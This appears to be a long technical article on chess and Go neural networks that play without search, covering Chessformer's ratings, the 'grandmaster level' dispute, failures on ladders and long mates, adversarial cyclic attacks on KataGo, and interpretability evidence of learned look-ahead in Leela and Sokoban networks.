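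Chessformer represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. Each token encodes what stood on its square in the current position and the previous seven. The network also receives repetition flags, so unlike the 270M model, it can detect repeated positions.

The next problem is to represent how squares relate to each other. Attention by itself takes no account of where a token stands, so a transformer needs some added information about position. The 270M model learns a separate label for each place in its line of input. Such a label describes one square at a time, but what matters in chess is often how two squares are related, such as whether they share a diagonal. Chessformer instead uses what Monroe and colleagues call geometric attention bias. The score that determines how much square *i* draws on square *j* has two parts:

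score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b_ij

The first part is ordinary attention. It compares a list of numbers q_i, computed from square *i*, with a list k_j, computed from square *j*, and d is the length of the lists. The second part, b_ij, depends on the two squares and on the position as a whole. The network computes it in three steps:

1. Compress all 64 tokens into one short list of numbers that describes the position.
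2. From this list, compute a set of mixing weights for each attention head. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.
3. Use the weights to add up a stock of templates, each of which is a 64-by-64 table of biases between squares.

With a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5, for example, ordinary attention gives high scores to the important pieces, and the bias gives high scores to the squares a rook's move away from c1. The knight scores high on both, so the rook's square draws most of its information from the knight's square. The biases also change during the game. One head's bias covers many kinds of piece movement in the opening and mostly king moves in the endgame.

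In tests with networks of about 4 million parameters, the geometric bias added 83 Elo points over a simple position label on each square, while a fixed bias for each distance and direction added 40. A network with the geometric bias and only 2.5 million parameters matched the larger network with simple labels.

To choose a move, the network computes two lists of numbers for each square, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a destination. It compares every start with every destination to produce a 64-by-64 table of scores. The table covers every move but does not specify which piece a pawn promotes to.

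Training uses games that an earlier Leela network played against itself while searching 600 positions per move. The network learns from the same two targets as AlphaZero's, but because the games already exist, training skips generating them, the step that takes the most computation. The trained network is stronger than the one that generated its games. In early experiments, networks trained on games from convolutional networks were as strong as those trained on games from transformers, which suggests that the strength of the search used to generate the games matters more than the kind of network guiding it.

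### More strength for less computation

Monroe and colleagues tested their 191-million-parameter network in a tournament modelled on the one by Ruoss and colleagues, and again fixed the 270M model's Elo rating at 2,299.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value | 2,466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
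| 270M transformer, value | 2,299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy | 2,096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network, value | 2,168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

Chessformer's policy is 75 points stronger than the 270M model and uses 56 times less computation. Most of that saving comes from evaluating each position once, while the 270M model needs one evaluation per legal move, which Monroe and colleagues count as 20 per position. The remaining factor of about 2.8 comes from a network that uses less computation per evaluation.

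A lead of 75 Elo points means an expected score of 0.61, and the margins of error are about half as large as the lead. An earlier version of the design gave a similar result. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports 1,000 games between a 243-million-parameter network and the 270M model. The network was rated 2,347 when it chose moves with its policy and 2,385 when it chose them with its value estimates. The advantage over the 270M model is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

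The convolutional network's rating also casts doubt on a label in the ChessBench paper. Ruoss and colleagues describe Leela's T82 as convolutional, but its policy rated 2,292, almost 200 points higher than that convolutional network's policy. In Lc0's *Best Networks*, a list of networks to download, T82's name has the same form as a known transformer's, down to the number of attention heads, so T82 is probably a transformer too. If so, the ChessBench table compares two ways of training transformers and provides little evidence on how transformers compare with older designs.

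Monroe and Chalmers also describe a position in which their network did better than a very large search. Leela was losing to Stockfish but could set up a fortress, a defence the stronger side cannot break. The network assigned 92.8% to the only drawing move and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as winning for itself, with a score of +7. A search that stops after a limited number of moves may never reach the point where the lack of progress becomes obvious, whereas a network can learn to recognise the structure. The position was chosen to make this point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

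### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

The ChessBench paper first appeared in February 2024 under the title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Critics then objected that the result wasn't new and that the evidence didn't support the word "grandmaster".

Leela's developers made the first objection. Lc0 (2024) tested its networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2,200 and 2,800. With value play, its newest networks solved clearly more than DeepMind's 270M model. Its BT4 network, using only its policy in a single pass, also did better than the 270M model did with value play. However, Lc0 took the 270M model's figures from a chart in DeepMind's paper rather than testing it on the same puzzles, and puzzles are an imperfect guide to playing strength.

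*Contra "Grandmaster-level chess without search"* (2024) used game results to estimate the rating of BT4's policy. That policy was 547 and 628 Elo points stronger than those of the two older Leela networks closest to AlphaZero. The essay added about 600 points to AlphaZero's policy rating, which was then 1,620, and estimated 2,220 for BT4. Ruoss and colleagues later rated AlphaZero's policy at 1,777, which raises the estimate to 2,377. *Beyond Search-Imitation* identifies the Chessformer rated 2,374 as a BT4 network, so with the later AlphaZero rating, the essay's method is off by only three points.

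The essay also counts one-ply value play as a search, though the 270M model scores moves without generating the positions they lead to.

A reader of the essay replies that DeepMind never claimed to have the strongest engine without search. The published paper reports higher ratings for Leela's networks than for its own. Its contributions are a public dataset, a controlled comparison of training targets, and a rating from games against people. Leela's developers have the better claim to strength, but the tests they published in 2024 used puzzles and games against other programs.

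The second objection is that a high Lichess rating may not mean grandmaster strength. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2,500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, which rates games played in person. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* guesses that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings, and perhaps more at the top, so 2,895 might only just reach grandmaster level. People also have to seek out and challenge a bot, so its opponents aren't a normal sample of players.

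One of the paper's authors replied that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people. He added that some of its lower-rated opponents were strong players using fake accounts. The essay's author accepted this. Another commenter, a regular Lichess player, wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of 2,600 to 2,800 there, which would put a rating of 2,895 well within grandmaster level.

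These replies settle the question for blitz, but not for slow games. People play much better when they have hours to think, as in classical chess, but the 270M model would play the same move however much time it had. Its standing relative to people should therefore fall as games get longer, though nobody has measured by how much. For this reason, *Beyond Search-Imitation*, published in 2026, describes these networks as "master" rather than "grandmaster" strength. It finds no evaluation of any of them at classical time limits. Apart from blitz on Lichess, the only games against people it found were a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100.

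The 270M model can fairly be described as grandmaster level in online blitz. Chessformer's policy is stronger against programs, so it is probably at that level too, although its rating doesn't come from games against people.

### Newer Leela networks

BT4 dates from early 2024, and its successors haven't clearly replaced it. According to Lc0, it still enters a version of BT4 in engine competitions. In *Lc0 Status Update*, Jung (2026) relays the developers' report that they tried to improve BT4 with further self-play but only got back to its previous strength. There had also been interruptions to training since January 2026, when a storage server went offline. *Beyond Search-Imitation* fine-tuned BT4 for play without search and gained at most about 17 Elo points.

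BT5, a larger successor to BT4, is unfinished. Barbosa (2025), in *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, expects it to be better than BT4 in correspondence chess, where a search can run for days. Kolby Mcgowan disagrees in the same discussion, writing that BT5 will never finish training, that it is slower than BT4 and weaker at equal search, and that "the only thing it is good at is policy". Those weaknesses matter for an engine that searches, but single-pass play depends only on policy. BT5 may therefore be the strongest single-pass chess player so far, though it has no published rating on the scale that puts BT4 at 2,374.

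## Ladders, long mates and encircled groups: where single-pass play fails

A policy network does the same amount of computation in every position. This makes forced sequences difficult, because the right move can depend on how the line ends, perhaps dozens of moves later. A search can follow the line move by move, but a network playing in a single pass has to judge it from the current position. Some of its mistakes come from this lack of search, but others come from evaluating the position wrongly, and a search that relies on the same network can repeat those.

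### A ladder, move by move

In Go, the empty points directly above, below, left and right of a stone are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour share their liberties, and a group with none left is removed from the board.

A ladder is a chase. In the diagram, X marks Black's starting stones and O marks White's. Odd numbers are Black's moves and even numbers are White's.

```
row 7    .  .  7  .  .
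row 6    .  3  6  8  9
row 5    X  2  4  5  .
row 4    X  O  1  .  .
row 3    .  X  .  .  .
column   3  4  5  6  7
```

The white stone starts with two liberties. Black takes one with move 1 and threatens to take the other, so White extends to 2. The two white stones now have two liberties, at 3 and 4. Black takes 3, White extends to 4, and the group again has two liberties, at 5 and 6. White has to extend every turn to avoid capture, and the chain grows diagonally toward the top right corner.

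If the rest of the board is empty, the chase ends at the edge, where an extension leaves the group with only one liberty. On a full-sized board this happens after White's 29th extension, and Black captures 30 stones on move 59.

If White also has a stone at column 14, row 14, ten rows above the start, White's chain connects to it at move 38 and has three liberties. Black can fill only one of them on the next move, so White escapes. Black's stones along the sides of the staircase are now weak, because a single white move can threaten two of them at once. Go players call the distant stone a ladder breaker. Black's first move would win 30 stones without the ladder breaker, but is a serious mistake when it is there.

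### Carrying information across the board

Most strong Go networks have been convolutional, so information typically travels at most one point per layer, including diagonally. The ladder breaker is ten rows from Black's first move, so it can't affect the probability of that move until the tenth layer. Crossing the whole board takes 18 layers. AlphaGo Zero's largest network has about 80 layers and ELF OpenGo's has about 40, so distance alone doesn't prevent either from evaluating the ladder correctly.

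Playing the ladder out inside the network would be harder. If each of the 59 moves took one layer, ELF OpenGo's network would run out of layers before the chase reached the edge. This count is rough because a layer might handle more or less than one move. A network could instead check whether a white stone stands near the diagonal, which takes far fewer steps.

Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, seems to use a shortcut like this. Its input contains the stones but no information about ladders. In 50 pairs of positions, where one position in each pair had a breaker and the other did not, its policy typically gave the laddering move a probability of 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked.

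Much of this judgement depends on one of the network's 256 feature maps, each a 19-by-19 grid of numbers. In one test, copying this map's values in the first five blocks of layers from a board with a breaker into the computation for the board without one produced about 80% of the breaker's effect on the move's log probability. But the map looks almost the same when there is no ladder on the board, so it seems to register a stone in a certain region rather than the outcome of a chase. The network also judges ladders much less accurately when the chase has already gone on for an unusually short or long time, a weakness that a general procedure for reading ladders shouldn't have.

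### Why ladders remain difficult

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *ELF OpenGo* that human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them very late in training. They tested their own program on 100 ladder scenarios throughout its training. Its play improved, got worse after each cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and then recovered, but it still made mistakes late in training. Using 6,400 rollouts per move instead of 1,600 generally helped, though mistakes remained. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise specific situations instead.

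A search of 1,600 rollouts can't settle a sequence of 59 forced moves because it isn't restricted to those moves and spends some of its visits on alternatives at every step. Wu notes that when all moves look equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy gives each forced move 90%. The share of visits that stays on the line for all 59 moves is then 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.2%, which is about three visits out of 1,600 and thirteen out of 6,400. In practice the evaluations also steer the search, and they can predict the outcome correctly before the sequence ends or mislead the search.

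KataGo avoids much of the problem by using ordinary code to work out ladders before the network runs. Four of the network's 18 input grids hold the results. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier, and the fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. KataGo's play "without search" therefore includes a small, exact look-ahead for this one tactic, so its rating without search isn't quite that of a network working from the stones alone.

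The contribution of the ladder inputs is unclear. When Wu removed all of KataGo's Go-specific inputs, along with two small rules about passing, its rating after about two days of training fell from 1,329 to 1,168. The removed inputs also covered liberties and territory that is certain to survive, so only part of the 161-point loss can be due to ladders. Removing global pooling lowered the rating slightly more, by 176 points. Global pooling summarises each feature map over the whole board and sends the result to every point, so information no longer has to travel one point at a time.

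Changing the network's architecture can also help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues built ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks that can relate points on the board however far apart they are. They trained two ten-block networks on a million human games, one entirely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks. They froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the defender in a ladder escapes.

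On 166,500 new ladders, half of them escapes, the convolutional network was right 59% of the time and ResTNet 80%. Predictions close to zero counted as wrong, so 59% is better than it sounds for a question with two answers. The test measures how much information about ladders the extra output could extract from each network, not how often either network plays the right move.

### Mates in one to five

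Forced sequences in chess can be graded by the number of moves to checkmate. In a mate-in-three puzzle, for example, the player to move can force checkmate on their third move. Two groups have tested how well Leela's BT4 network solves such puzzles with its policy alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the April 2026 figures, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports the August 2026 figures.

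| Mate in | Solved, April test | Solved, August test | Implied accuracy on the first move, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% | 75.2% |

At every turn in the August test, the network had to choose a move that kept the forced mate, so longer puzzles gave it more chances to go wrong. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing each score by the score for mates one move shorter. This assumes that after a correct first move, the network faces an ordinary puzzle of the shorter length. Even with this correction, accuracy falls gradually as the mate gets further away. The network still solves most mates in five, which run to nine moves counting both sides.

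The two tests gave different results for mates in five. The Lichess label "mate in five" also covers longer mates, which the August test left out. Leaving them out should have made the August test easier, so it doesn't explain that test's lower score.

A policy network can also miss a mate in one. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2 raises the mating move's probability to 91.7%, although that pawn has nothing to do with the mate. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would never make this mistake. BT4 gets nearly all mates in one right, so distance doesn't explain its mistake here.

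### Training the policy to play alone

*Beyond Search-Imitation* tests whether different training can correct some of these mistakes without adding search, by fine-tuning BT4 on self-play games in which neither side searches.

Here the value output v runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a move leads from position s to position s′, the training calculates its advantage:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

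If White's expected score was 0.55 before the move and Black's is 0.30 after it, White's is now 0.70. The advantage is 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15, so training makes the move more likely. Training makes moves with a negative advantage less likely.

Training on this rule alone destroys variety. Starting from the opening position, the resulting policy put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of four moves. This is a problem because the program learns only from the moves it tries. *Beyond Search-Imitation* therefore adds a penalty that compares the new policy π with the original policy π₀:

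β · Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a))

The sum runs over all legal moves, and β is usually 0.01. The penalty grows when the new policy gives little probability to a move that the original policy rated highly. If the original probability was 30%, reducing it to 3% contributes 0.3 · ln 10 = 0.69 to the sum, and reducing it to 0.3% contributes 1.38. If the original probability was close to zero, reducing it further adds almost nothing. The paper calls the method prior-directed exploration.

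After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, and accuracy on a broad set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The network was no larger and still chose each move in a single pass, so some of its failures on long mates came from its training rather than the lack of search.

Playing strength hardly changed. The version trained on puzzles alone improved much more on the hardest puzzles, from 60% to 68%, but lost about 260 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169 and lost 730. *Beyond Search-Imitation* attributes the loss of strength to training on a fixed set of outside positions rather than on positions the network reaches in its own games.

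The self-play training corrected some kinds of mistakes much more often than others. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the 231,739 puzzle positions where it had to move.

| Probability the original gave the right move | Positions it got wrong | Share now right |
|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| over 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

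In 71% of the failures, the right move was the network's second choice. The network may find some of these moves in its middle layers and override them at the end, as happens in a smaller Leela network. Second-choice mistakes are also the easiest for a tree search to correct, because the search soon visits a move with a high prior.

The zero in the first row doesn't show that a single pass can't find those moves, because the program rarely tried them, the penalty didn't encourage trying them, and the training was short. A different method might do better.

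### A ring of stones that KataGo thinks is safe

The cyclic attack on KataGo exposes a different kind of failure, because it works even when KataGo does an enormous amount of search. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

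The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. A human player would notice the danger and save the ring, but KataGo typically estimates its own winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

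| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

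The search fails because it relies on the same network. If the policy assigns low probability to the attacking moves, the search rarely explores them, and if the value output rates the ring as safe, the few visits they get show no danger. The search finds contrary evidence only when it follows a line far enough for the capture to become obvious.

An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues was easier to stop. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and this attacker led KataGo's policy to pass while behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched with only eight visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, although a slower version that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%. A rule against passing too early defeated the attack completely.

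The activations of KataGo's network also suggest that the cyclic attack exploits a faulty evaluation. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by one stone, so that the ring is complete in one and has a gap in the other. The activations stay similar through layer 25, then a few channels diverge sharply in layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels. A surrounded group survives if it has two separate internal spaces, called eyes. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the error is that the network passes evidence of an eye from stone to stone, so the evidence can travel around the ring and be counted twice.

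### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

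Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using later versions of KataGo and a stronger defence. They spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

| Defended program | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
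| KataGo, May 2024 | another retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The last attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. The new attacks vary the shape of the ring and the stones inside it. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo doesn't transfer what it learned from one to the next. The defences made attacks harder, especially against large searches, but a new attacker could still beat every defended program.

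Tseng and colleagues also tested whether convolution caused the weakness. They trained a professional-level Go program built on a vision transformer, and it also lost to cyclic attacks. This makes ResTNet's results less reassuring. Starting from positions with a ring already on the board, the original attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and ResTNet in only 24%. But Ju and colleagues didn't report training a new attacker against ResTNet, and KataGo's repairs also looked successful until someone trained new attackers against them.

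### What more search can repair

Adding search while keeping the network fixed can help tell these failures apart by showing how quickly the mistakes disappear. In the ChessBench tests, Leela's policy alone failed on 11.4% of puzzles, and 400 simulations reduced this to 0.4%, so most of those failures came from missing search. When a line ends in checkmate, the rules determine the result, so the search no longer depends on the network's evaluation of the position.

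Ten million visits reduced KataGo's loss rate against the cyclic attack only from 100% to 72%. More search would presumably prevent some of the remaining losses, since the capture is visible on the board once it happens. But an amateur avoids the same mistake with far less calculation, so the main fault is in the evaluation.

Extra search visits help with ladders because the sequence is forced and has a clear end, but the network's mistaken judgements along the way can keep the search from reaching that end. Nobody has published comparable failure rates for single-pass play and search on the same set of ladders, so the size of each effect is unknown.

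A faulty evaluation can also persist through training. If the error carries over into the searches used for training, the network may learn to reproduce it. In self-play, the opponent has the same flaw and is unlikely to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely reason why so many Go programs share the cyclic weakness, even though each has played millions of games against itself.

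## Look-ahead found inside search-free networks

Leela's policy network solves most mates in five in a single pass. Researchers have examined its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, to find out whether it works out the future moves or recognises patterns that tend to come before a mate.

### One knight sacrifice, three experiments

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies T82, the Leela network whose policy plays about as well as the 270M model. T82 has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can examine what the network stores about a single square.

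Jenner and colleagues examine a position where White has a mate in two. White's knight jumps to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn. That opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count both players' moves, so the rook's move is the third. The knight move is good only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should hold information about h4 while choosing the knight move.

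*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses such information:

1. Run the network on the position and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on an altered position in which the knight move no longer works. Here the alteration is on h6.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one square in one layer, substitute the activations from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the knight move's probability falls.

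A large fall means the overwritten activations held information the network needed. In the early layers, h6 matters most because the two positions differ only there. In the late layers, g6 matters most because the network computes a move's probability from its starting and ending squares. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, which is empty in both positions.

The same sequence appears in the average over 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measure the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that play no special role lowers them by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

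*Attention ablation* cuts a connection between squares. Each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. In one layer-12 head, L12H12, the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's is often large. Setting this one weight to zero lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and it typically lowers them more than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

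Other heads match the way pieces move. T82 has 29 "rook heads", which mostly connect squares a rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information they carried out of its landing square. If a rook lands on h4, the network could use these connections to register what a rook there would attack. Blocking them lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

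*Probing* checks whether information is present in the activations at all. A probe is a small model that learns to read something off them. Jenner and colleagues' probe gives each square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

Here h_y and h_1 are the lists of activations at square y and at the square where the first move lands, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score, and it is correct up to 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a network with random weights, so it isn't solving the puzzles itself. The patching and ablation results matter more, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

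### Puzzles selected to require look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only 2.5% of them. A puzzle had to pass three filters:

- A tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gives each of the player's correct moves at most 10%, so the moves are hard to find.
- T82 gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The tiny network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is obvious.

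The filters favour sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The effects are weaker in the remaining 17%, where the special weight in head L12H12 matters less than the rest of the head.

Selecting puzzles that the network already solves was reasonable, because an experimenter needs to know which future moves to look for, but it limits the conclusions. The results don't show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary games, or whether it also looks ahead along wrong lines and is misled by them. Without failed puzzles for comparison, they also don't show whether T82 misses other puzzles because its look-ahead fails. The 92% applies to forced lines with one clear continuation. In a position with several reasonable replies, the third move depends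 on what the opponent chooses, so no probe could predict it as well.

### Seven moves, and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on T82 to longer puzzles. Probes can still find some information about the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. The signal is weak, though stronger than on a random network. Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead near that move.

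The network's computation depends heavily on the kind of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where their moves land. L12H12 is important when the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three land on different squares, no single head matters much. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't.

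Within these limits, the network seems to reuse the same mechanism at different points in a sequence of moves. A capture on the square where a piece has just landed, followed by a move to a new square, produces a strong effect whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A memorised combination would not carry over to later moves in this way.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good, each leading to its own continuation. Overwriting the square where one line's third move lands often made the other line's first move more likely. This is evidence that the network represents both continuations. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so anything that makes one move less likely raises the combined probability of the others.

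When the opponent's move (the second or fourth) lands on a square that no other move lands on, patching that square has almost no effect, although probes find some information there. This is odd because the opponent's replies matter as much as the player's own moves in a tree search. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the player's first move look any worse, so patching may be a poor way to detect whether the network considers that reply.

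### Solutions that the last layers override

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles that T82 gets wrong. It uses a method called the logit lens to find the move the network would play at each layer. The method switches off everything the later layers would add and sends the result straight to the output stage. Each layer can then play chess on its own, and the experimenters entered these players in a tournament.

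| Move read after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Playing strength changes little between layers 5 and 11, then rises sharply from layer 12, where attention head L12H12 carries information about the third move back to the first. This is consistent with look-ahead making the network stronger, but many other heads in the same layers could also contribute to the rise. The middle layers may also contain more useful information than their ratings indicate, because the output stage was trained to read only the last layer.

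Some correct solutions appear in a middle layer but are gone by the final layer. To study these "forgotten" puzzles, the experimenters reused Jenner and colleagues' filters, but kept positions where an earlier layer finds the right first move and the full network doesn't. The full network also had to find the rest of the solution once the first move was played. This left 8,648 puzzles.

The network shows signs of look-ahead even on puzzles it fails to solve, where it represents the winning continuation but plays a different move. A probe finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles in the same study. In one mate-in-two puzzle, setting a single weight in L12H12 to zero cuts the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

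In the forgotten puzzles, the network usually plays a safer move than the solution. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network chooses a quiet move. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the policy chose. In 63%, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must lower its rank.

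The experimenters then tried to undo the preference for safety. They took measures such as king safety and the opponent's threats from an old version of Stockfish, and calculated how much the network's choice of moves favours each one:

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s))

Δc is the sum, over all legal moves m, of the move's probability π(m) times the change it makes in the measure c between the present position s and the next position s′. If a quiet move with probability 80% adds 0.2 to a safety measure and a sacrifice with probability 20% subtracts 0.5, then Δc is 0.16 − 0.10 = +0.06, a slight preference for safety. The gradient of Δc shows how to change the activations to weaken that preference, and the experimenters added such a change to every position at layer 13.

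Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random changes had much less effect. However, the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so some of the 71.7% may come from making sacrifices more likely in general, whether or not the network had computed their consequences.

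When the experimenters ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the solution, so the training target doesn't explain the forgetting. More likely, the network learned a preference that works well in ordinary positions, where most sacrifices fail, and applies it too widely.

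### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues traced the computation in BT4, a stronger Leela network, without deciding in advance what to look for. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". They then switched features off one by one to find the 100 that most affect a given move.

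The two moves that BT4 ranks highest depend on mostly different features. On average, they share about 13 of their 100 features each, an overlap of 7% when measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. When BT4 rates one move much higher, the overlap drops to 1.6%, or about three features. In those positions, features strongly affect others that support the same move but hardly affect those that support a different one.

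The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel and compare them at the output. In a tree search, by contrast, the results for one move determine how much computation is spent on the others.

BT4's missed mate in one shows how such an assessment can go wrong. The queen's capture on h7 is checkmate because a bishop on d3 guards that square and no black piece can recapture. BT4 represents both facts. Three features carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and blocking that connection lowers the mating move's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature correctly marks g7, but not h7, as covered by Black's rook. Copying that feature onto h7 makes the network treat the pawn there as defended and lowers the probability to 9.3%.

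Switching off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raises the mate's probability to 90.6%, almost as much as removing the pawn from the board does. The pawn protects White's queen, and Lin and colleagues think that without it the network treats the queen as in danger and favors queen moves. This can be only part of the explanation, since directly suppressing the feature for queen exchanges raises the probability by less than four percentage points. Whatever the full explanation, the network appears to add up evidence for each move without automatically giving checkmate priority.

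### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. Sokoban has no opponent, which makes plans easier to identify than in chess.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on Sokoban by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. Their network, DRC, keeps a grid of activations that matches the layout of the board. The main version passes this grid through three layers, three times for every move, and carries it over from one move to the next. The network therefore has a memory, unlike the chess networks, and can continue working on a plan while it executes the first steps.

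DRC solved 99% of new levels after a billion steps of training. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and an agent that runs simulations in a learned model solved 84%. DRC also did well on levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, though nothing on the board had changed. A simpler network with memory did not improve with the extra time.

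*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that extra thinking time helps most on levels with long solutions. On some levels, an agent without it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six steps of thinking prevent the mistake.

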